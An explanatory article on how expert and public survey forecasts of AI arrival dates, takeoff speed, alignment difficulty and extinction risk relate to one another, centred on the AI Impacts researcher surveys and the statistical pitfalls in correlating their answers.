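# How Forecasts of AI Arrival, Takeoff Speed and Catastrophe Correlate in Surveys

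## What the forecasts are and what it means for them to correlate

For more than a decade, researchers have surveyed AI specialists, practised forecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Most of the questions concern four things: when AI will match people across nearly all work, how fast it will improve after that, how hard it will be to make such systems do what their makers intend, and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. The answers correlate if, for example, people who expect human-level AI within a few years also tend to expect extremely rapid improvement afterward and a high risk of extinction. Surveys can test whether people answer this way. If the four answers move together, much of the disagreement about AI may stem from a single underlying dispute. If they do not, two people can agree about the danger while their expected dates differ by half a century,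 and evidence that settles one dispute may not settle the others.

### The four forecasts

Many of the standard question wordings come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. The questionnaire included questions related to all four forecasts, so it can supply an example of each.

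A person's timeline is their forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, usually summarised as the year by which they give it a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each; the other half received three years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analyst turns such answers into a timeline by fitting a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions, and both steps call for judgement. The combined forecast in 2023 was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

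That date depends heavily on the wording. Respondents who filled in years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. Other studies ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and each sets its own threshold. Analyses that compare timelines with other answers should therefore keep the wordings separate. If half the sample gives dates twice as distant only because of the wording, the extra variation will hide some of any correlation between timelines and views on risk.

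Takeoff speed is how fast AI and technology advance once AI reaches roughly human level. Grace and colleagues presented respondents with the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They then asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer fell in the middle band, 41–60%, as it had in 2016 and 2022. Surveys can also ask for the probability that much stronger AI follows within some number of years. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, summarises a 2014 survey of experts about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance that it would arrive within thirty.

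People use the word "takeoff" for different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, contrast two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and fast if it lasts minutes or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If AI improved rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deployed it, takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition while the economy had barely grown. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a person can expect AGI soon and still expect gradual progress afterwards. Neither definition links an early date to a fast takeoff, so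 any correlation between them in a survey has to come from what the respondents believe.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the problem, in which a machine does exactly what people ask for and not what they want, and asked respondents how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. About 36% chose "harder" and 21% "much harder". These answers rank alignment against other research problems and don't give a probability. A researcher who finds all of AI easy and one who finds all of it nearly hopeless could both choose "as hard as other problems", so the question is only a rough measure of how hard respondents think alignment is, the belief that matters most in arguments about catastrophe.

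A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a disaster, and it means little unless the outcome and time limit are known. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 people for the probability that future AI advances lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A second set of respondents answered a version that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Their median was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Estimates are much higher for milder outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030. The threshold for "catastrophic" started at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses,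 so someone could agree with that judgment and still put the probability of extinction at 0.1%.

### Correlation, and why ranks matter

A correlation coefficient, usually written *r*, is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of answers follow each other along a straight line. Take each person's date and subtract the average date. Take the same person's risk estimate and subtract the average risk. Multiply the two differences, and add up the products over everyone. People who are above average on both answers, or below average on both, push the sum up; people who are above on one and below on the other push it down. Dividing by the spread of the two sets of answers keeps the result within its limits:

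*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one answer that a linear fit on the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.3 corresponds to 9%. The sign of *r* depends on how the analyst codes the timeline. If people who expect AGI earlier also tend to see more danger, the correlation is negative when the timeline is an arrival year and positive when it is the probability of AGI by a fixed year.

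This formula works poorly for risk estimates, because most are small and a few are very large. Imagine five people who expect HLMI in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and who put the chance of extinction at 70%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% respectively. The ordinary coefficient is −0.66, which looks like a strong tendency for people who expect HLMI sooner to give higher risks, but the first person's answers alone produce it. Among the other four, each later date comes with a higher risk.

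A rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces each answer with its place in the order, so 70% counts only as the highest of five, however far it is from the rest. For these five people the rank correlation is exactly 0, which is a fairer summary of a group in which one person's answers pull the correlation one way and the other four pull it the opposite way.

Real answers have the same lopsided shape. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the answers of language models with those of the 1,321 researchers from the 2023 survey. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, yet the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. On an ordinary scale, the gap between 0.1% and 1% looks tiny next to the gap between 10% and 70%, although the first is a factor of ten and the second a factor of seven.

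Kauk therefore plotted the answers on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Analysts can also compute a correlation on logarithms, but zero has no logarithm. Kauk drew every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of the axis, which is harmless in a chart. To compute a correlation, though, an analyst has to decide whether to treat "0%" as one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the choice can change the result.

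It is also unclear how literally to take the small numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods discusses an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines a median of 5%, since a person who means 0.0001% would more naturally type 0% or 1%. This defence is reasonable for medians but weaker for a correlation on logarithms, because if some of the people who typed 1% meant 0.0001%, their answers should be four orders of magnitude lower. A correlation on ranks is less affected, because those people stay near the bottom of the order either way. However, ranks don't show the size of disagreements, and they can't separate the many respondents who type the same round number.

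### Three patterns that share one name

Writers on AI forecasts use "correlation" for three different observations. The strictest is the individual-level correlation, a coefficient computed across people from each person's answers to two questions. It requires raw responses from people who answered both. AI Impacts gives most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which keeps the questionnaire short but leaves fewer people who answered both. In 2023, 299 people judged the intelligence explosion argument, and about half of all respondents received the general extinction question, so around 150 people probably answered both. With 150 pairs, chance alone can easily produce an *r* of 0.1 in either direction.

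A group-level gap is a difference between the typical answers of two groups. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and AI Impacts adds that the same respondents gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. This doesn't show whether, among researchers who studied in Asia, those with the earliest dates are the most worried. They could be the least worried and the gap between the groups would be the same. Conversely, two groups could have identical medians even if dates and risks were strongly correlated among the individuals in each group.

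Averages can also move together over the years, and journalists notice this pattern most readily. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined HLMI date came forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, while the median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report in Portfolio on the 2024 survey, puts the date at 2042 and the median risk at 10%. Neither change shows whether the people who expect HLMI sooner are also the ones who see more risk. If every respondent brought their date forward by five years and left their risk estimate alone, the average date would change but the correlation coefficient would not, because each person's date would be as far from the average as before. The surveys also reach different people each time, and from 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two.

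### How a date gets inside a risk estimate

One link between timelines and catastrophe estimates is a matter of arithmetic. McAleese observes that the risk from superintelligent AI this century depends on two quantities: how likely people are to build it this century, and how likely a catastrophe is once they have. The same holds for AGI. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems,

dated risk = P(AGI by the deadline) × P(catastrophe by the deadline, given AGI by then)

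Suppose two people both put conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI has arrived, at 10%, and both expect any catastrophe to follow soon after arrival. One gives AGI a 90% chance by 2100 and the other gives it 45%, so their dated risks, the probabilities of catastrophe by 2100, are 9% and 4.5%. In a survey that asked only for dated risk, the first person would seem twice as worried as the second, though they agree about how dangerous AGI is. The ratio can be larger for an earlier date. If they give AGI a 60% and a 15% chance by 2050, their dated risks are 6% and 1.5%, a factor of four.

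If a population of such people all gave a conditional risk of 10%, their dated risk would correlate perfectly with their probability of AGI by the deadline. So when a study finds that people with short timelines give higher risks by 2050 or 2100, some of that correlation follows from how dated risk is defined, and the interesting question is how much correlation remains beyond that.

The researcher surveys include risk questions both with and without the assumption that HLMI will arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked about long-run effects, they told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so the answers are conditional risks. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. Their general extinction question has no deadline and doesn't assume HLMI will exist, so a person who doubts that it will ever arrive can answer low for that reason alone. A third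 wording set a limit of 100 years, and its mean was 14.4%, against 16.2% for the general wording. The small difference is unsurprising, since the 2123 deadline is 76 years after the group's combined date for HLMI.

A person may also believe that early arrival is more dangerous in itself, which does not follow from arithmetic alone. McAleese guesses that the risk would have been about 50% had superintelligence arrived in 2022, and that each further year of alignment research lowers it by roughly one percentage point. On those figures, which McAleese calls very uncertain, arrival in 2032 carries a 40% risk and arrival in 2062 a 10% risk. The rate of decline depends on how hard alignment is, so a person's forecast of that difficulty also affects their estimate of the risk. People who reason this way will show a link between timelines and *conditional* risk, and that link would be evidence that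 they think time to prepare matters.

### Who answered which questions

The AI Impacts surveys are among the few studies that cover all four forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together domain experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled the American public about extinction risk.

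| Study | Who answered | Year | Forecasts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machine learning researchers | 2016 | All four; catastrophe only as an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
| AI Impacts survey | 738 machine learning researchers | 2022 | All four |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | All four |
| AI Impacts survey | 1,580 AI researchers | 2024 | All four |
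| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters and domain experts | 2022 | Timeline, catastrophe |
| Rethink Priorities poll | US public | 2023 | Catastrophe |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Standing panel of experts | From 2025 | Timeline, through dated milestones |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 international experts | 2025 | Catastrophe, with a milder outcome and a five-year limit |

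## Timelines and extinction risk in the large surveys of machine learning researchers

The AI Impacts surveys, formally the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, have collected AI timelines and extinction risk estimates from thousands of researchers. Grace and colleagues do not report the correlation between the two in the main text or the appendices, and nobody appears to have published it for the 2016, 2022 or 2024 surveys. Readers can only infer the link from the questionnaire's design and from comparisons between groups, which don't all suggest the same relationship.

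### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading venues. In 2022 it contacted a random half of those who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two machine learning conferences, because the other half were assigned to a different survey. Of the people it contacted, 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 researchers, of which 18,459 worked, and offered each person $50 or an equivalent reward for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

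The 2016 survey was much smaller, with 259 answers to the HLMI question and 97 to the FAOL question. AI Impacts describes its response rate as somewhat higher than in 2023.

The team ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers have unusually short timelines, the survey is missing some of the people whose answers would be most informative about a link between short timelines and high risk estimates.

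### How the questionnaire splits respondents

Each respondent in 2023 saw a randomly assigned part of the questionnaire. The software first assigned each person, with equal probability, to the fixed-years framing (giving probabilities for set years) or the fixed-probabilities framing (giving years for set probabilities), which they kept throughout. For HLMI, the set years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead instead of the usual 10, 20 and 50, because the team kept a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency.

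The software also chose whether each person would forecast HLMI or FAOL. HLMI received 1,714 usable answers and FAOL 774. The FAOL group first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate just before forecasting the automation of all jobs may be one reason their dates are so much later.

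Everyone was supposed to answer the long-run question, which assumes HLMI and asks people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". In all, 2,704 people did. Each person then received one of three questions about extinction:

- The general wording, which about half of respondents received, asks about extinction or disempowerment and sets no deadline.
- The loss-of-control wording, for about a quarter, gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
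- The 100-year wording, for the remaining quarter, repeats the general wording and adds "within the next 100 years".

AI Impacts describes these random assignments as uncorrelated with one another, apart from the framing, which stays fixed for each person. Being asked about HLMI therefore doesn't change a respondent's chance of receiving a particular extinction wording, and the published counts are enough to estimate how many people answered any two questions:

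expected pairs = (answers to the date question × answers to the risk question) / 2,778

For HLMI and the general wording, this gives 1,714 × 1,321 / 2,778, or about 815 people. If the two answers were unrelated, 95% of samples of that size would show a correlation no stronger than the value in the last column below.

| Date question | Risk question | Expected pairs | Range of *r* from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
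| HLMI | Long-run "extremely bad" outcome | 1,670 | ±0.05 |
| HLMI | General wording | 815 | ±0.07 |
| HLMI | Loss-of-control wording | 408 | ±0.10 |
| HLMI | 100-year wording | 404 | ±0.10 |
| FAOL | General wording | 368 | ±0.10 |

The true counts are probably a little higher, since people who gave a usable date were more likely to finish the survey. If they all finished, the second row would have about 860 pairs.

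The 2023 survey is therefore large enough to detect even a weak link, but the 2022 survey is too small. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general wording and 461 gave a usable HLMI date. Around 90 to 130 people did both, and with so few, chance alone could produce a correlation of nearly 0.2. If the 2024 questionnaire split people in the same proportions, about 460 of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question would have received the general wording and also given an HLMI date.

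An analyst could compute these correlations today, because Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised 2023 data. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points to Adamczewski's open-source code for analysing them. Almost all the questions match those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), though the 100-year wording is new.

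Researchers could use the three wordings to test why a link exists. If people who forecast early dates also forecast high risk only because earlier AI has more time to cause harm before a deadline, the correlation should be strongest for the 100-year wording and close to zero for the long-run question, which assumes HLMI. If they think early arrival is itself more dangerous, the correlation should also appear in the long-run answers.

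### Why the two framings need separate analysis

In 2023, forecasts under the fixed-years framing put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 17 under the fixed-probabilities framing. The software assigned the framing at random, so this gap has nothing to do with how dangerous respondents think AI is, and pooling the two groups weakens any real correlation between timelines and perceived risk.

The size of the effect depends on how much dates vary within each framing. Suppose their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is *s* years in both halves, and the averages of the two halves are *d* years apart. The variance of the pooled dates is then *s*² + (*d*/2)², and a correlation of *r* within each half becomes

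*r* × *s* / √(*s*² + *d*²/4)

If *d* is 17 years, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.27 when *s* is also 17 years and to 0.23 when *s* is 10. The loss is modest, and an analyst can avoid it by computing the correlation within each framing and averaging the two results.

The two halves also answered different questions. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing state the year by which they give HLMI a 50% chance. Those in the fixed-years framing give probabilities for set numbers of years, and may never reach 50%. If a respondent gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 40, their 50% date is later than any they considered and depends on the curve the analyst fits to the three answers. It would be safer to use their 20-year probability, which needs no curve, and reverse the sign of the result before comparing the two halves.

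Answering habits could also create a spurious correlation. Some people answer 50% when they have no idea. In the fixed-years framing, this makes them seem to expect HLMI very soon, and if they also answer 50% for extinction, they seem very worried. The same habit can't produce an early date in the fixed-probabilities framing, where respondents give numbers of years. A correlation that appeared only in the fixed-years half would therefore be suspicious.

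Some people answered "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years. The team recorded these answers as 100,000,000 years, so only a rank correlation can include them without distortion.

### The spread of risk estimates

Researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. In 2023, 47% of those who received the general wording gave extinction a probability of at least 10%, as did 51% for the loss-of-control wording and 41% for the 100-year wording. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the mean across all three wordings was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave at least 25%. A Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, puts the mean at 18%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". He lists the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%,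 10% and 25%, which means that about a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

A small shift in answers can double the median, because people prefer round numbers and few answers fall between 5% and 10%. The median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or more. This may explain why the loss-of-control wording had twice the median of the general wording in 2023, although it describes a narrower event. The share answering 10% or more was 51% for the loss-of-control wording and 47% for the general wording, and with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

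It also matters for comparisons between groups. If one group has a median of 10% and another 5%, their answers may differ only slightly.

### Regions differ on dates, and partly on risk

The best published clue to a link between timelines and risk is where respondents studied. Grace and colleagues found in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023 that people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America. In 2023 the gap was 11 years between the 624 respondents who had studied in Asia and the 985 who had studied elsewhere, 414 of them in North America.

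The median estimate of extinction risk was 10% for respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Taken alone, this suggests that forecasts of earlier AI arrival are associated with higher estimates of risk.

Answers to the long-run question, which asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists, complicate that reading. People who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America gave the same median probability, 5%, to an "extremely bad" outcome. But the Asia group was more hopeful, giving "extremely good" outcomes a median of 15%, against 10% for the North America group, and less weight to outcomes that were bad "on balance".

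Part of the difference may arise because the extinction questions, unlike the long-run one, don't assume that HLMI will arrive, and respondents from Asian universities may be more confident that it will. But this can hardly explain a doubling, because the other respondents would have to think HLMI at most half as likely ever to arrive as the Asian group does, and the combined forecast already reached 50% by 2047. The jumpiness of medians probably contributes too, as does the long-run question's requirement that the five probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves less for bad outcomes when people give more to good ones.

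Even a consistent gap between regions would be weak evidence of how dates and risk correlate among individuals. If the Asian group, about 39% of those who forecast HLMI, differed from the rest by a third of a standard deviation on both dates and risk, that difference alone would produce a correlation of 0.39 × 0.61 × (1/3)², or about 0.03, across the whole sample. Any larger correlation would have to come from differences among people who studied in the same region.

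### Optimists who fear the worst

In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from HLMI. Net optimists, who put more total probability on good outcomes than on bad ones, made up 68% of the sample. Nearly half of them (48%) nevertheless put the risk of an extremely bad outcome, for example human extinction, at 5% or higher. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

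Net optimists were still less likely to give high risk estimates. Among them, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with roughly 79% of other respondents. The 79% is calculated from the figure for the whole sample, which was 58%. Net optimists account for about 33 of those 58 percentage points, so the other 25 must come from the remaining 32% of respondents.

A link between early timelines and high extinction estimates could arise without greater pessimism. Someone who expects HLMI soon might also expect it to change the world more, and so give higher probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. To separate this explanation from pessimism, an analyst would also need to correlate dates with the "extremely good" answers. If people with earlier dates gave higher probabilities to both extremes, early dates would go with high stakes in general, and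 "worry" would be a poor name for the pattern.

How much people have thought about the subject could also link their timelines to their extinction estimates. Respondents who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about how machines smarter than people would affect society had a median extinction estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues don't report whether the first group also expects HLMI earlier. If it does, the amount of thought could produce a correlation between dates and risk even if neither belief leads to the other. Grace and colleagues also point out that worry may lead people to think more, so the comparison can't show that thinking about the subject makes people more worried.

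One table in the paper's appendix seems to show a far bigger contrast than the 9% and 5% medians, but its numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, so the medians are safer evidence. In the table, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot and 34% of the 621 who had thought little put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. That makes about 1,000 people. In the full sample of 2,704, about 1,030 people (38%) put *at least* 10% on such an outcome. If the table were right, almost none of the roughly 970 respondents who had thought a moderate amount would have put more than 10% on it, which is very unlikely. A threshold of 5% would fit better, because the two groups together average 58%, the same as the share of the full sample who gave 5% or more.

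Seniority has little to do with researchers' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive or how likely extremely bad outcomes are. Neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect on HLMI dates, though each comparison used only about 210 to 230 people. Among researchers with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

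### Who chooses to answer, and what they mean

Critics who think the surveys exaggerate researchers' fears most often argue that worried people are more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

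Almost all respondents (95%) reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts also considers a worst case, in which the least worried 5% of people left early and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% had thought about these impacts "a great deal", and AI Impacts uses this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample.

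A self-selected audience gives an idea of how much self-selection could matter. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard University event about AI risk answered a question adapted from the general wording. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The comparison is rough because the audience chose from ranges of probability, saw a slightly different question and answered more than two years later. But if the 10.3% of researchers who had thought "a great deal" about the subject were all as worried as that audience, the mean among the other researchers would still be about 12%.

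These arguments are convincing, but they mostly concern people who opened the questionnaire. About 85% of those invited in 2023 did not respond, and most of their views are unknown. The team used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates and higher extinction estimates, so AI Impacts argues that the low response from Asia makes the published results look less alarming than they should.

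Besides the worry that people who type 5% mean a far smaller number, critics object that the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers very different events. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Portfolio notes that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. These results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. But the ambiguity matters for correlations, because a respondent who pictures people losing political power to machines may see a connection with the date of HLMI that someone who pictures everyone dying does not.

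The objection about funding is weaker. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the 2023 survey, and critics suggest that the team might shape its methods to please these funders. AI Impacts replies that such funding is easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. Outsiders can't check the team's motives, but they can check that it registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance, published the questions and released the data.

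None of these replies settles whether self-selection distorts the link between timelines and risk. Suppose the two are unrelated in the whole field, but researchers rarely answer the survey unless they expect HLMI soon or worry about extinction. Nearly all respondents with late dates would then be worried, while those with early dates would include both worried and unworried people. Worry would therefore be associated with later dates in the sample. If researchers who expect HLMI early really are more worried, the same selection would hide some of that association. The selection may have been stronger in 2024, when only 10% of those invited replied.

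## Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty in the same researcher surveys

AI Impacts also asked respondents how fast progress would be after HLMI and how hard they think alignment is. Grace and colleagues report the answers to each question separately, without correlating them with HLMI dates or extinction estimates. Their comparisons by region, seniority and prior thought cover only dates and outcomes. Readers can only infer whether takeoff and alignment views go with the other forecasts from the wording of the questions, the spread of the answers and how the answers changed between surveys.

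### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

The idea behind the takeoff questions dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that people would then not need to invent anything else. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes Good's condition that the machine remain sufficiently controllable. His argument therefore involved both takeoff and alignment, which the survey treats as separate topics.

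For the first takeoff question, respondents read the argument that a feedback loop in AI research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold, then choose one of five probability bands for the argument being broadly correct. For the second, they estimate how likely a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress is two years and thirty years after HLMI. For the third, they estimate how likely AI is to be vastly better than people in every profession after the same two intervals. The table gives the median answers, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

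| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Dramatic speed-up, 2 years after HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatic speed-up, 30 years after HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than people, 2 years after HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than people, 30 years after HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

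The table stops at 2023 because Portfolio's account of the 2024 survey concentrates on arrival dates and extinction estimates.

Four of the five medians are the same in all three surveys, and the fifth rose by ten points between 2016 and 2022. The questions barely changed between surveys, so changes in wording probably aren't hiding a larger shift. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so it doesn't fit into the series.

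Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent does not expect an intelligence explosion but gives it a substantial probability. A chart caption in their paper sounds stronger, stating that since 2016 a majority has rated a tenfold speed-up within five years of HLMI as at least an "about even chance". But the median answer falls in that middle band, so a majority also rated it as an even chance or less. The chart's percentage labels are also reversed, with "quite likely" beside 0–20%, so a correlation that used them would have the wrong sign.

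The medians are higher for a dramatic speed-up than for AI that is vastly better than people. Respondents may think that technology can accelerate sharply while AI is only somewhat better than human workers. This is plausible because HLMI is by definition also cheaper, and a company could run many copies. But different people may have answered the two questions. In 2022, 738 respondents gave 1,096 answers to the three questions, so some people answered more than one. The 879 answers in 2023 could have come from about 300 people or from nearly 900.

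### Takeoff starts the clock at HLMI

All three questions concern the speed of progress after HLMI, so they are logically separate from the arrival date. Two researchers could both expect AI to be vastly better than people by 2060, one expecting HLMI in 2030 followed by thirty years of gradual improvement and the other expecting HLMI in 2058 followed by a two-year takeoff. They would give very different answers to the third question.

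Had AI Impacts asked for the year of superintelligence instead, a correlation with the HLMI date would have been built in. Call the HLMI date *T* and the gap between HLMI and superintelligence *G*, so that superintelligence arrives in year *T* + *G*. If *T* and *G* are unrelated across people, the correlation between *T* and *T* + *G* is

*r* = σ<sub>T</sub> / √(σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>G</sub>²)

where σ is the standard deviation of each quantity. If HLMI dates have a standard deviation of 20 years and gaps one of 15, *r* is 0.8, even though people who expect HLMI sooner don't expect a faster takeoff.

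Given the questions AI Impacts asked, forecasts of HLMI's arrival and of takeoff speed could be correlated in either direction. A researcher who thinks AI is already speeding up AI research may expect both early HLMI and a fast takeoff. Another may think HLMI requires an idea no one has had yet, and so expect it to arrive late but abruptly, because decades of progress will have made computing cheaper by the time someone finds the idea. If the sample contains both kinds of people, the overall correlation could be close to zero even though each person's views are coherent.

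It is also unclear whether HLMI is the right starting point. The feedback argument begins when AI does nearly all research and development, which could happen before machines can do every task. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042 that AI could run a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, five years before the combined date for HLMI. Yet the respondents who forecast occupations expected AI researchers to be fully automated later than the rest expected HLMI. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2040 and reach HLMI in 2055 might expect the explosion to be over by 2055. They could reasonably give a low probability of a further speed-up after HLMI, and their answer would look like a forecast of slow takeoff.

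### Thirty years is too long a window

The 2026 debate about fast takeoff is mostly about the next few years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and an OpenAI employee who reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That question was about what researchers want, and they can favour a slowdown without expecting a fast takeoff.

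The thirty-year questions don't address this dispute. If HLMI arrives in 2042, the combined date in the 2024 survey, the thirty years end in 2072. Bostrom counts a takeoff of decades as slow, so someone who expects a slow takeoff can still assign a high probability to a dramatic speed-up within thirty years. Many respondents may therefore expect nothing unusual in the first few years, even though the median probability was 80%.

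Even together, the two-year and thirty-year answers don't show when in between a respondent expects vastly better AI. Two people could both give it a 10% chance two years after HLMI and a 60% chance after thirty, while one puts nearly all of the 50-point increase in the third, fourth and fifth years and the other puts it in the last decade. Their answers would be identical, though they disagree about what people are now arguing over. An analyst looking for a link between fast takeoff and high risk would do better to use the two-year answers or the feedback question, which has a five-year limit.

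### How hard, how important and how valuable

AI Impacts summarised Russell's version of the alignment problem and asked respondents how important it is. It also asked them to compare it with other problems in AI on how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is.

In 2023, 41% of respondents called the alignment problem very important and 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. More than half rated it harder or much harder than other problems, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. The 2022 answers followed the same pattern, and respondents in both years rated the problem more important, more urgent and harder than respondents did in 2016.

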